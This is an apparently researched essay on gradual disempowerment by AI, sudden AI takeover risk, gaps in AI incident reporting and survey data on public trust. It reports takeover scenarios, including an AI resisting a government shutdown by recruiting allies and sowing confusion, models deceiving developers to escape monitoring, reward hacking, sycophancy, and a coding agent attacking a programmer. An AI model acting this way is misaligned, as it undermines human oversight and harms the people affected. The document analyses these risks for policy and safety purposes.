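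The argument about governments is similar. A state that lives on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work. If it lives mainly on taxes from AI companies, it has much less to lose by neglecting them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. A government that no longer needed its citizens might still treat them well out of decency, habit or respect for the law, but it would have lost one strong reason to do so. Even the cruellest governments of the past relied on people, which gave those people some leverage, and states that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell apart.

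This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose customers to a faster firm that lets AI decide. Employers also have to pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules for them, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If young people think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms will have more reason to automate the work.

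Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment, which differ in severity. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They would have twice as much as before, but four-fifths of the economy would serve purposes they didn't choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because no one maintains the supply chains humans need.

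Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe by almost any standard. Whether relative disempowerment would be one depends partly on what people value. One view is that it would be an enormous loss even if no one's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. Someone who cares mainly about people's comfort might not mind much.

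The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

### Would people have time to stop it?

One objection is that slow change gives people time to correct it. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), which he describes as very rough notes. People may notice an AI takeover or a coup too late to respond. Gradual disempowerment would be easier to study once it had begun, and people would have better tools for dealing with it, so Davidson suggests leaving most of the work until then.

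Whether that's wise depends on whether people can still reverse the change once they understand it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano compared future AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people had delegated nearly all their work. He said that by then people would have no one else to do it, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. On this view, people have much less time to act once the harm is plain than at the beginning, when it is small and disputed.

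*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a government might gradually lose control of its decisions to AI. Officials hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. With less practice, their judgement gets worse, which makes it sensible to hand over more. Eventually they can't challenge the AI's decisions even if they want to. Each step seems reasonable, but the paper assumes that nobody interrupts the process. A government could, for example, make its officials practise without AI, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand.

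Warnings might also never come. Christiano pointed out in 2019 that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failures that would persuade them to act.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about politics. It proposes putting AI agents inside corporations with human owners, and considers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment. It replies that the remedies will mostly be political, since humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This is a fair point about the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the right to vote is worth less once a government no longer depends on voters for anything else. They also expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion.

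Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the most detailed critique of both gradual theories in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance, through feedback loops that only make things worse. He argues that people actually interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

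Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results. He thinks people may react strongly enough to the mere expectation of superhuman AI to change how companies develop it, or to prevent it. He calls this a "social singularity".

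His criticism of the feedback loops is largely right. Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, for example, treats resistance only as something that provokes more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They suggest that people might try to protect their economic position through politics and culture, while companies used their growing wealth to push both in the opposite direction. That explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't show that it usually would.

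But Jedlička's examples are not very reassuring either. By his own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He also accepts that societies may have avoided such traps partly by luck, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. And if a backlash against AI turned violent, it could be the shock that Kasirzadeh fears. Jedlička's argument gives us reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be better.

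Much of the disagreement is about how much a country would lose by keeping people in charge. If a country that insists on human decisions grows slightly more slowly, some countries will probably accept the loss, and others can learn from them. If it falls far behind its rivals economically and militarily, as Christiano expected in 2019, it may not be able to keep people in charge. None of these writers estimates how large the loss would be.

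### Could human owners and aligned AI prevent it?

Davidson's main objection is that someone will own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, since they can be copied quickly. Governments could also tax anything left over. People with money could then pay for culture that suited them and hire AI to look after their interests. Davidson accepts that this could leave most of the wealth with very few people, but some humans would remain in control.

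Kulveit commented on Davidson's post that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people would rely even more on the state to treat them well. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That's true, but a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, while the same loss could ruin her if her work were worth nothing.

Kulveit also doubted that formal power would remain real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government uses them. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and the later kings who gave way peacefully had seen what happened to those who refused. On this reading, the history of monarchy is a better precedent for a violent takeover by AI than for a gradual one.

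The argument about owners is strongest against the claim that everyone would lose power. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition disempower them too, if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He guesses that competition disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want. He finds it more convincing that market forces could gradually disempower everyone except a small elite. That would still be an enormous slow harm to everyone else, so his criticism narrows the claim more than it refutes it.

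Aligned AI might also help people notice slow harms and respond to them, as the researcher Carl Shulman argued in the comments on *What failure looks like*. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expected them to use it immediately to make better-aligned AI and to undo most of the manipulation that came from chasing clicks. If they could no longer do that, he expected them to lose nearly everything soon. Either way, society wouldn't stay long in the half-controlled state that Christiano described. Davidson similarly argues that millions of AI researchers would be thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans during the years that disempowerment takes to unfold.

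This reply assumes that people would want the warning. Davidson tested his own view by making the strongest case he could against it. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell less and less truthful AI. People dismiss those who still use truthful AI and treat their warnings as attacks. Rival countries can't coordinate, partly because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a promise. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale unlikely. The evidence that people prefer sycophantic chatbots gives the first step some support, but it comes from conversations about personal quarrels. People may well want more honesty when their savings or their lives are at stake.

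### Sudden loss of control

Even if these arguments succeed, a sudden catastrophe could matter more, and Christiano's own view has moved in that direction. In November 2026, he opened his Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

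Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would still be very high if they did. He put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, which is different from the chance that it would take over (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). All of these numbers are one expert's judgement. Christiano knows the field unusually well and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

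If Christiano is even roughly right, the chance of takeover in the first three years is about 50%, more than 150 times the slow path's 0.3% risk of collapse over the same period in the toy calculation. The slow path's 27% risk over 30 years would then apply only to the half of possible futures in which people were still in charge after year three. The slow path would be the larger danger only if takeover were much less likely than Christiano thinks, or if slow harms were much more dangerous than the invented numbers suggest.

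His warning is closer to his 2019 post than it may seem. He wrote then that faster AI progress would make failure more likely to resemble the familiar sudden takeover. He conceded to Shulman that the slow phase could be brief, perhaps about a year, and that the first half of the post was misleading in that sense. He had focused on that phase because he thought it was people's last chance to prevent disaster. In 2026 he was also still concerned about reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. According to Patel, he thinks that fixing these and building better graders will help for only the next few generations of models. The biggest change is how little time he thinks is left. In 2019 he had also expected, as his middle guess, that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

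An AI takeover could also count as an accident, because its developers wouldn't intend it and it could kill people directly within a short period. Christiano used the word when he told the audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Comparing slow harms only with robotaxi crashes therefore leaves out the accident that most worries many AI safety researchers. The claim that slow harms matter more is much easier to defend when the comparison is with a few dozen road deaths than with even a small chance of losing control of AI altogether.

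However, slow harms could make a sudden takeover easier. In another of the lectures, which Gibbs (2026) describes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano imagined a government trying to shut down a dangerous AI. The AI could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other. Ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing its power. People who already distrusted their government would presumably be more likely to blame it and less willing to cooperate with a shutdown. But in Christiano's example the AI causes much of the confusion, so a more trusting society might be only slightly better protected.

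## Why do incident records miss slow harms?

The count of a few dozen fatal accidents came from incident databases, which contain very little about slow harms such as weakened trust or distorted judgement. This is weak evidence that slow harms are rare, because an entry usually begins when someone notices a particular event and reports it, and a slow harm may involve no such event.

### Six filters

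*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. The table applies them to the Santa Monica crash and to the imaginary user whose chatbot persuades her she needn't apologise to her brother.

| Filter | Driverless car hits a child | Chatbot flatters a user |
|---|---|---|
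| Detection: someone notices the harm | The girl falls down in a busy street | The user likes the answer and notices nothing wrong |
| Attribution: someone sees that AI played a part | The car has no driver | She thinks the estrangement is her brother's fault |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Video and an emergency call | A chat log, which she may delete |
| Disclosure: someone with the record reports it | Federal rules oblige the company to | Neither she nor the company has much reason to |
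| Capture: a database picks up the report | Journalists cover the crash | There is no article to find |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | An event with a date and an injury | No event |

Some victims of diffuse harms would complain if they could. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where most people don't speak English. None of the people it penalises can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the system eventually disappears without anyone having identified the pattern.

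A harm has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so modest disadvantages at each one multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an acute harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a diffuse harm has a 30% chance. About 53% of the acute harms would be recorded but only 0.07% of the diffuse ones, so a threefold disadvantage at each filter becomes a 729-fold disadvantage overall.

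Combining databases helps less than their totals suggest. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, but the two probably draw on many of the same news reports. The OECD's total is also inflated, because its software can count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. The severity of incidents is hard to judge as well. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Harmonics* that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they have incomplete information.

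### What gets through

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor. The most common harm to individual children was sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates, with 316 incidents, while compulsive use accounted for 79. The researchers warn that this ranking reflects what people report, since dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce anything to report.

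The coding scheme included categories for the erosion of trust in public information, economic manipulation and the destabilisation of society, but no incident received any of these codes. That's not very surprising for a collection about children. Each incident could also have only one code for its wider effects, so any secondary effect on trust would have gone unrecorded.

Jiao and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot companion on Character.AI, and they coded the harm as loss of life. The relationship developed gradually, but it is in the database because the boy died. A teenager who only grew lonelier over the same months would probably not have been recorded.

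Companies' own reports leave out even more. US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare these reports with incident databases. They found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether the reports mentioned that type of risk.

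Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms (disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information people rely on, and centralised power). In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, which owns Google, had disclosed the first type of risk but not the second. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all incidents.

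These social harms were in the databases, so they had already passed all six filters. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies leave them out of their disclosures because they cost the company little. A person can sue a company that violates their privacy, but when public information gets worse for everyone, usually no particular person has a claim. The study can't confirm this explanation, because its data cover what companies disclosed and not what the incidents cost them. It also leaves out private companies, which included OpenAI at the time.

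Disclosure can change quickly, though. Before 2024, filings missed the risk type in 85% of incidents where AI demeaned or stereotyped a social group. Since then, they have missed it in only 3%. Over the same period, the figure for social system harms fell only from 99% to 96%.

### Separating danger from use

Even a complete database would be easy to misread. The number of incidents in it is roughly

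recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that people report.

Suppose the number of recorded AI incidents doubles in a year. People may be using AI twice as much, each use may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be reporting twice as large a share of incidents. The count would also double if use tripled, each use became half as dangerous, and the share reported rose by a third (3 × ½ × 4/3 = 2). A headline about "twice as many recorded AI incidents" would be accurate in all four cases, even though AI would have become safer to use in the last one.

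Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors. They start with a precise question of the form: among [subjects] that [have some opportunity to be harmed], how many [harmful events] occur per [period]? An analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two successive periods, using the best evidence available:

1. A direct measurement, such as the crash reports companies have to file.
2. An estimate pieced together from partial sources.
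3. A range suggested by experts.
4. Nothing, if the evidence is too poor. The analyst then declines to classify the trend.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together give one of four categories:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep watching closely |
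| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still at risk | Receding: carry on as before |

Reporting bias matters less in a comparison of two periods than in a raw count, because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. The comparison is still biased if journalists became more interested in AI between the two periods, as they probably did after ChatGPT appeared.

### Chatbots and self-harm

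The main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The example covers two periods, 2024 and 2025.

The databases were of little use for finding a trend. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but several of the 12 described a general pattern or a safety test rather than an affected person. In the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found only one affected person for 2024 and four for 2025 after removing duplicates and general stories. They required at least three matching entries in each period to support a trend.

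They therefore built an estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of Americans who use any chatbot in a given week. It rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
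3. They multiplied those conversations by the share of bad responses, based on OpenAI's tests of its own models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44% (1.67 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56). The classification is "mitigating", even though on these figures 1.6 million more conversations a year went badly.

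To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from those ranges many times. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The method uses the difference, 68%, as its confidence in the direction of the trend, and divides it between mitigating and escalating in proportion to those draws. The final weights are 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

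The same method gives a 91% weight to "mitigating" for automated-vehicle crashes, most of which only damaged property. Reports rose from 537 to 1,021 between 2024 and 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. This result is firmer mainly because the law requires companies to report these crashes.

The self-harm estimate has weaknesses that the weights don't capture. All of the improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to every other chatbot, including companions built to agree with their users. The tests used "challenging" conversations, so applying the percentages to ordinary ones probably overstates the harm in both years. Many of the users who got bad responses may also have come to no harm, or may have had nobody else to talk to.

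Annual totals also hide changes within each year, and here they make the problem look as though it was still growing. The same inputs imply about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, even though the number of users grew sevenfold. The weekly number rose steeply between those dates, then fell when OpenAI changed its models.

### Which incidents would reach the authorities?

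Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a harm is growing. Governments also have to decide which incidents deserve a response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for escalating an incident to international coordination, based on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No existing rule excludes it, as some do for military uses.
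3. It belongs to a short list that always warrants escalation, such as help with a chemical weapon or a developer losing control of a model.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors consider them together.
5. It did a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of severity.
6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. It did permanent damage in one country that affects others.
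8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems.

An incident doesn't have to meet all eight. The first two work as entry conditions, and the others offer different routes to escalation or to a lesser "alert". Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, with these results:

- **Escalated (5):** espionage by state-sponsored hackers using Claude Code; a flood of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; and a network of websites that planted propaganda in AI training data.
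- **Alert (2):** an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work.
- **Discarded (3):** an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

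The psychological harm qualified for escalation only because assessors could group many conversations that shared a root cause. Even so, Gomez and colleagues found that neither this case nor the deepfakes reached level 4 in any one category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these scores together, so a stricter assessor might not have escalated either case.

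They identified four design faults in existing rules:

1. The rules often wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. By contrast, international health rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox.
2. They assess each incident alone. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and each image by itself might have scored only 2 or 3 for severity. EU rules for financial firms already require them to add up related computer failures.
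3. Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test, while others are so high that fairly serious harms fall below them.
4. They treat every harm as an event, including harms that are continuous.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers were testing criteria they had written themselves. But the faults they describe are visible in the laws.

### Two legal definitions

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident counts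 as causing a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have, without it.

The flattering chatbot would probably not meet this definition even if it counted as a high-risk system, because nobody could show that a particular user would otherwise have phoned her brother. The draft guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a chatbot that pleases its users may be working much as its makers intended.

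But the definition does cover some diffuse harms. The draft guidance counts psychological illness if it seriously impairs daily life, and infringements of fundamental rights if they are significant and on a large scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, much like the one that Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to miss. This harm seems easier to count because the victims have a legal right that someone can cite.

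The European Commission expected these reporting rules to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment has since postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for others. This will probably delay most of the reports too. The most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind popular chatbots, come under a separate duty, which requires companies to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

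*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is narrower. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The others are tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) where this causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

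A single death can be enough for a report, although the famous threshold suggests otherwise. If an AI's flattery makes ten million decisions slightly worse, the harm doesn't qualify for one, however large the total damage, because it doesn't come from a single incident and flattery isn't one of the listed dangers. Those include helping to make weapons of mass destruction and evading human control.

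Neither law will add much to the public databases. EU companies report to the authorities rather than the public. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, though the state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

### Harms with no start or end

The fourth design fault is the hardest to repair. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing harm across a large population that has no clear start, no end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the gradual decline of reliable information.

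An alert system built for events can't handle a continuous harm. A harm that is always present and always crosses borders meets the criteria for escalation every day. If officials respond every day, escalation no longer signals urgency, but if they decide not to respond, no later event will prompt them to reconsider.

Banks face a similar problem with fraud. Some customers lose money to fraudsters every day, so a bank can't call an emergency meeting about each theft. It works out a normal level of losses, decides how much more it will tolerate, and investigates when losses exceed that limit. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. Developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. They would be alerted when a harm became more frequent or more severe, or began to affect different people.

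None of the three steps has happened yet. OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", and the two categories only partly overlap. Both companies have published these counts occasionally rather than as a continuous series. They have the least incentive to report what they find, so Gomez and colleagues argue for making reports compulsory.

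A poorly chosen baseline could hide the slow harms the system is meant to detect. Suppose a harm grows by 1% a month, and the alarm sounds when it is 20% above its average for the previous 12 months. The harm will always be about 7% above that average, so the alarm will never sound, even though the harm will have grown by 82% after five years. If the baseline were fixed at the first month's level, the alarm would sound after 19 months. Gomez and colleagues suggest alarms for sustained increases as well as sudden ones, which would help. But no baseline can show whether the harm was already unacceptable when measurement began.

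### Could any gradual change count as a harm?

The opposite worry is that a record that included every gradual change would soon be useless. People write fewer letters than they used to, and many can't find their way around without a phone. Someone could describe either change as a slow harm affecting millions. The European Commission makes a similar argument for its narrow reading of "serious", saying that without a filter, authorities would receive a stream of reports that required no action.

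More monitoring also produces more false alarms. If a regulator tracks 100 harms that aren't changing, and each alarm has a 5% chance of going off by chance each month, it will get about five false alarms a month on average. Officials who have investigated dozens of these may not take the next one seriously.

The monitoring question helps avoid counting every change as a harm, because an analyst has to say who is at risk, from what exposure, and which countable event makes them worse off. "AI is making people shallower" is too vague to meet that requirement. Mengesha and colleagues also say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents, which would exclude many changes that aren't harmful overall. People can still agree on what happened and disagree about whether it was bad.

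The analyst must also be willing to give no answer. Under their rules, that happens when the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, when experts can't agree on a range, or when the trends in harm and exposure are too uncertain to tell apart. Three of their worked examples end this way:

- **Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.** Campaigners have documented about two a year, but nobody keeps a full count of how often state and local police search for a face. The available figures are too far apart to support even a rough estimate.
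- **AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.** In one company's data, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. Attacks that fail mostly go unreported, so exposure is unknown.
- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints of investment fraud rose by about half, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

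In each of these cases, good evidence shows that harm occurs, but not how it is changing over time. Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a finding because it shows which data someone needs to collect. For harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report, they recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

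## Is AI reducing public trust?

A loss of trust rarely produces a reportable incident, but pollsters have measured trust for decades. Their surveys show that Americans have become much warier of AI since 2021 and trust in news is at its lowest since 2015. It is less clear whether AI caused the fall in trust in news, which began before chatbots existed. There is no good evidence that AI has made people trust each other less. Some distrust may also be good for people, because some of what they are asked to trust doesn't deserve it.

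### Trust in what?

"Public trust" can refer to at least four things:

- **AI systems:** whether a chatbot's answer is right, or a driverless car will stop.
- **AI companies:** whether the people who build these systems are honest and careful.
- **News and other evidence:** whether a report, photo or recording shows what really happened.
- **Other people and institutions:** whether strangers, courts and governments will behave decently. This includes generalised trust, the belief that most people can be trusted.

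Different kinds of trust can change separately, or in opposite directions. Someone may trust a chatbot to convert a recipe to metric but not trust its maker with her medical history. If she falls for a fake photo, she may trust photos less and the newspaper that exposed the fake more. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to. Some may have trusted AI partly because they had a low opinion of people.

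### Attitudes to AI and its makers

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys of American adults. It left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, it found 3%.

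All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University phoned 1,397 adults in March and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good. The share of optimists in Quinnipiac's poll is almost four times that in Pew's, probably in large part because so many of Pew's respondents chose the middle answer. The finding that pessimists outnumber optimists is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how many optimists there are.

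When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now nearly six to one. Pew has changed the wording slightly. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may have sounded less threatening. That could explain some of the shift, but probably not most of it.

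These questions don't measure trust directly, though. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who fears that AI will become too powerful may still fully trust its answers.

Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI, and the American trend doesn't hold worldwide. In many countries, people's hopes and fears have both grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. It found that 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while the share who felt nervous about them rose by two points to 52%. Belief in the benefits rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year.

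The same Ipsos survey asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Among Americans, 31% did, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 54% across all countries and 81% in Singapore. But when Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44% said yes. The 13-point gap between these two similar questions is larger than most of the yearly changes that get news coverage.

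Many people also dislike or distrust AI companies. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people distrust both AI and the executives who promote it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain told YouGov they weren't fans of the AI giants. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion article, reports that a majority of voters in the US doubt that AI executives will put society's interests first when they make decisions. These figures describe attitudes in 2026 and don't show whether trust has changed over time. They also mix dislike with distrust, and a person can dislike a company but still expect its product to work.

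### People use AI more anyway

While American attitudes toward AI soured, its use grew quickly. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has surveyed the same six countries since 2024: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The share of people who use a generative AI tool every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026 (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

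The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, with Simon as lead author, added Australia, Finland and Norway to the countries it covers. When asked why they used AI, 64% of people chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

Most users trust the answers AI gives them. Among people who had asked AI factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who had asked for advice. These figures may be high partly because people who distrust AI don't use it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Users' good experiences with chatbots could also explain this gap.

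People seem to judge the answers AI gives them separately from AI's effects on society or journalism. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12% of people in the nine countries are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Wary poll answers like these are therefore a poor guide to how carefully people check a chatbot's advice.

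### Trust in news

The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly Digital News Report. Only 37% said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015.

Chatbots can't have directly caused much of the fall in trust in news, since only about 10% of people use them for news in a given week and 1% call them their main source. AI could still reduce trust indirectly, for example by filling social media with convincing fakes. But Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) lists other likely causes. Many people dislike how publishers cover immigration, inflation and wars, and many now get their news through social media and video sites, which they trust less. Trust in most individual news brands has held up. Someone who switches from a newspaper she trusts to a video feed she doesn't will report less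 trust in the news she sees, even if her opinion of the newspaper hasn't changed.

The changes also differ between countries. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports falls of five points in both the US and the UK, but small rises in Germany, Japan, Spain, Singapore and Kenya. Chatbots are available in all these countries, so their arrival alone can't explain the pattern. In 26 countries, 70% of respondents thought media owners had undue influence on the news, and just as many thought politicians did.

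### Do fakes make people doubt real evidence?

Experiments can help show whether AI is reducing public trust, which surveys can't settle. In a 2020 study, the communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) of Barack Obama. More people were left unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. In 2022, the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning voters about deepfakes made them more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and didn't help them spot fake ones.

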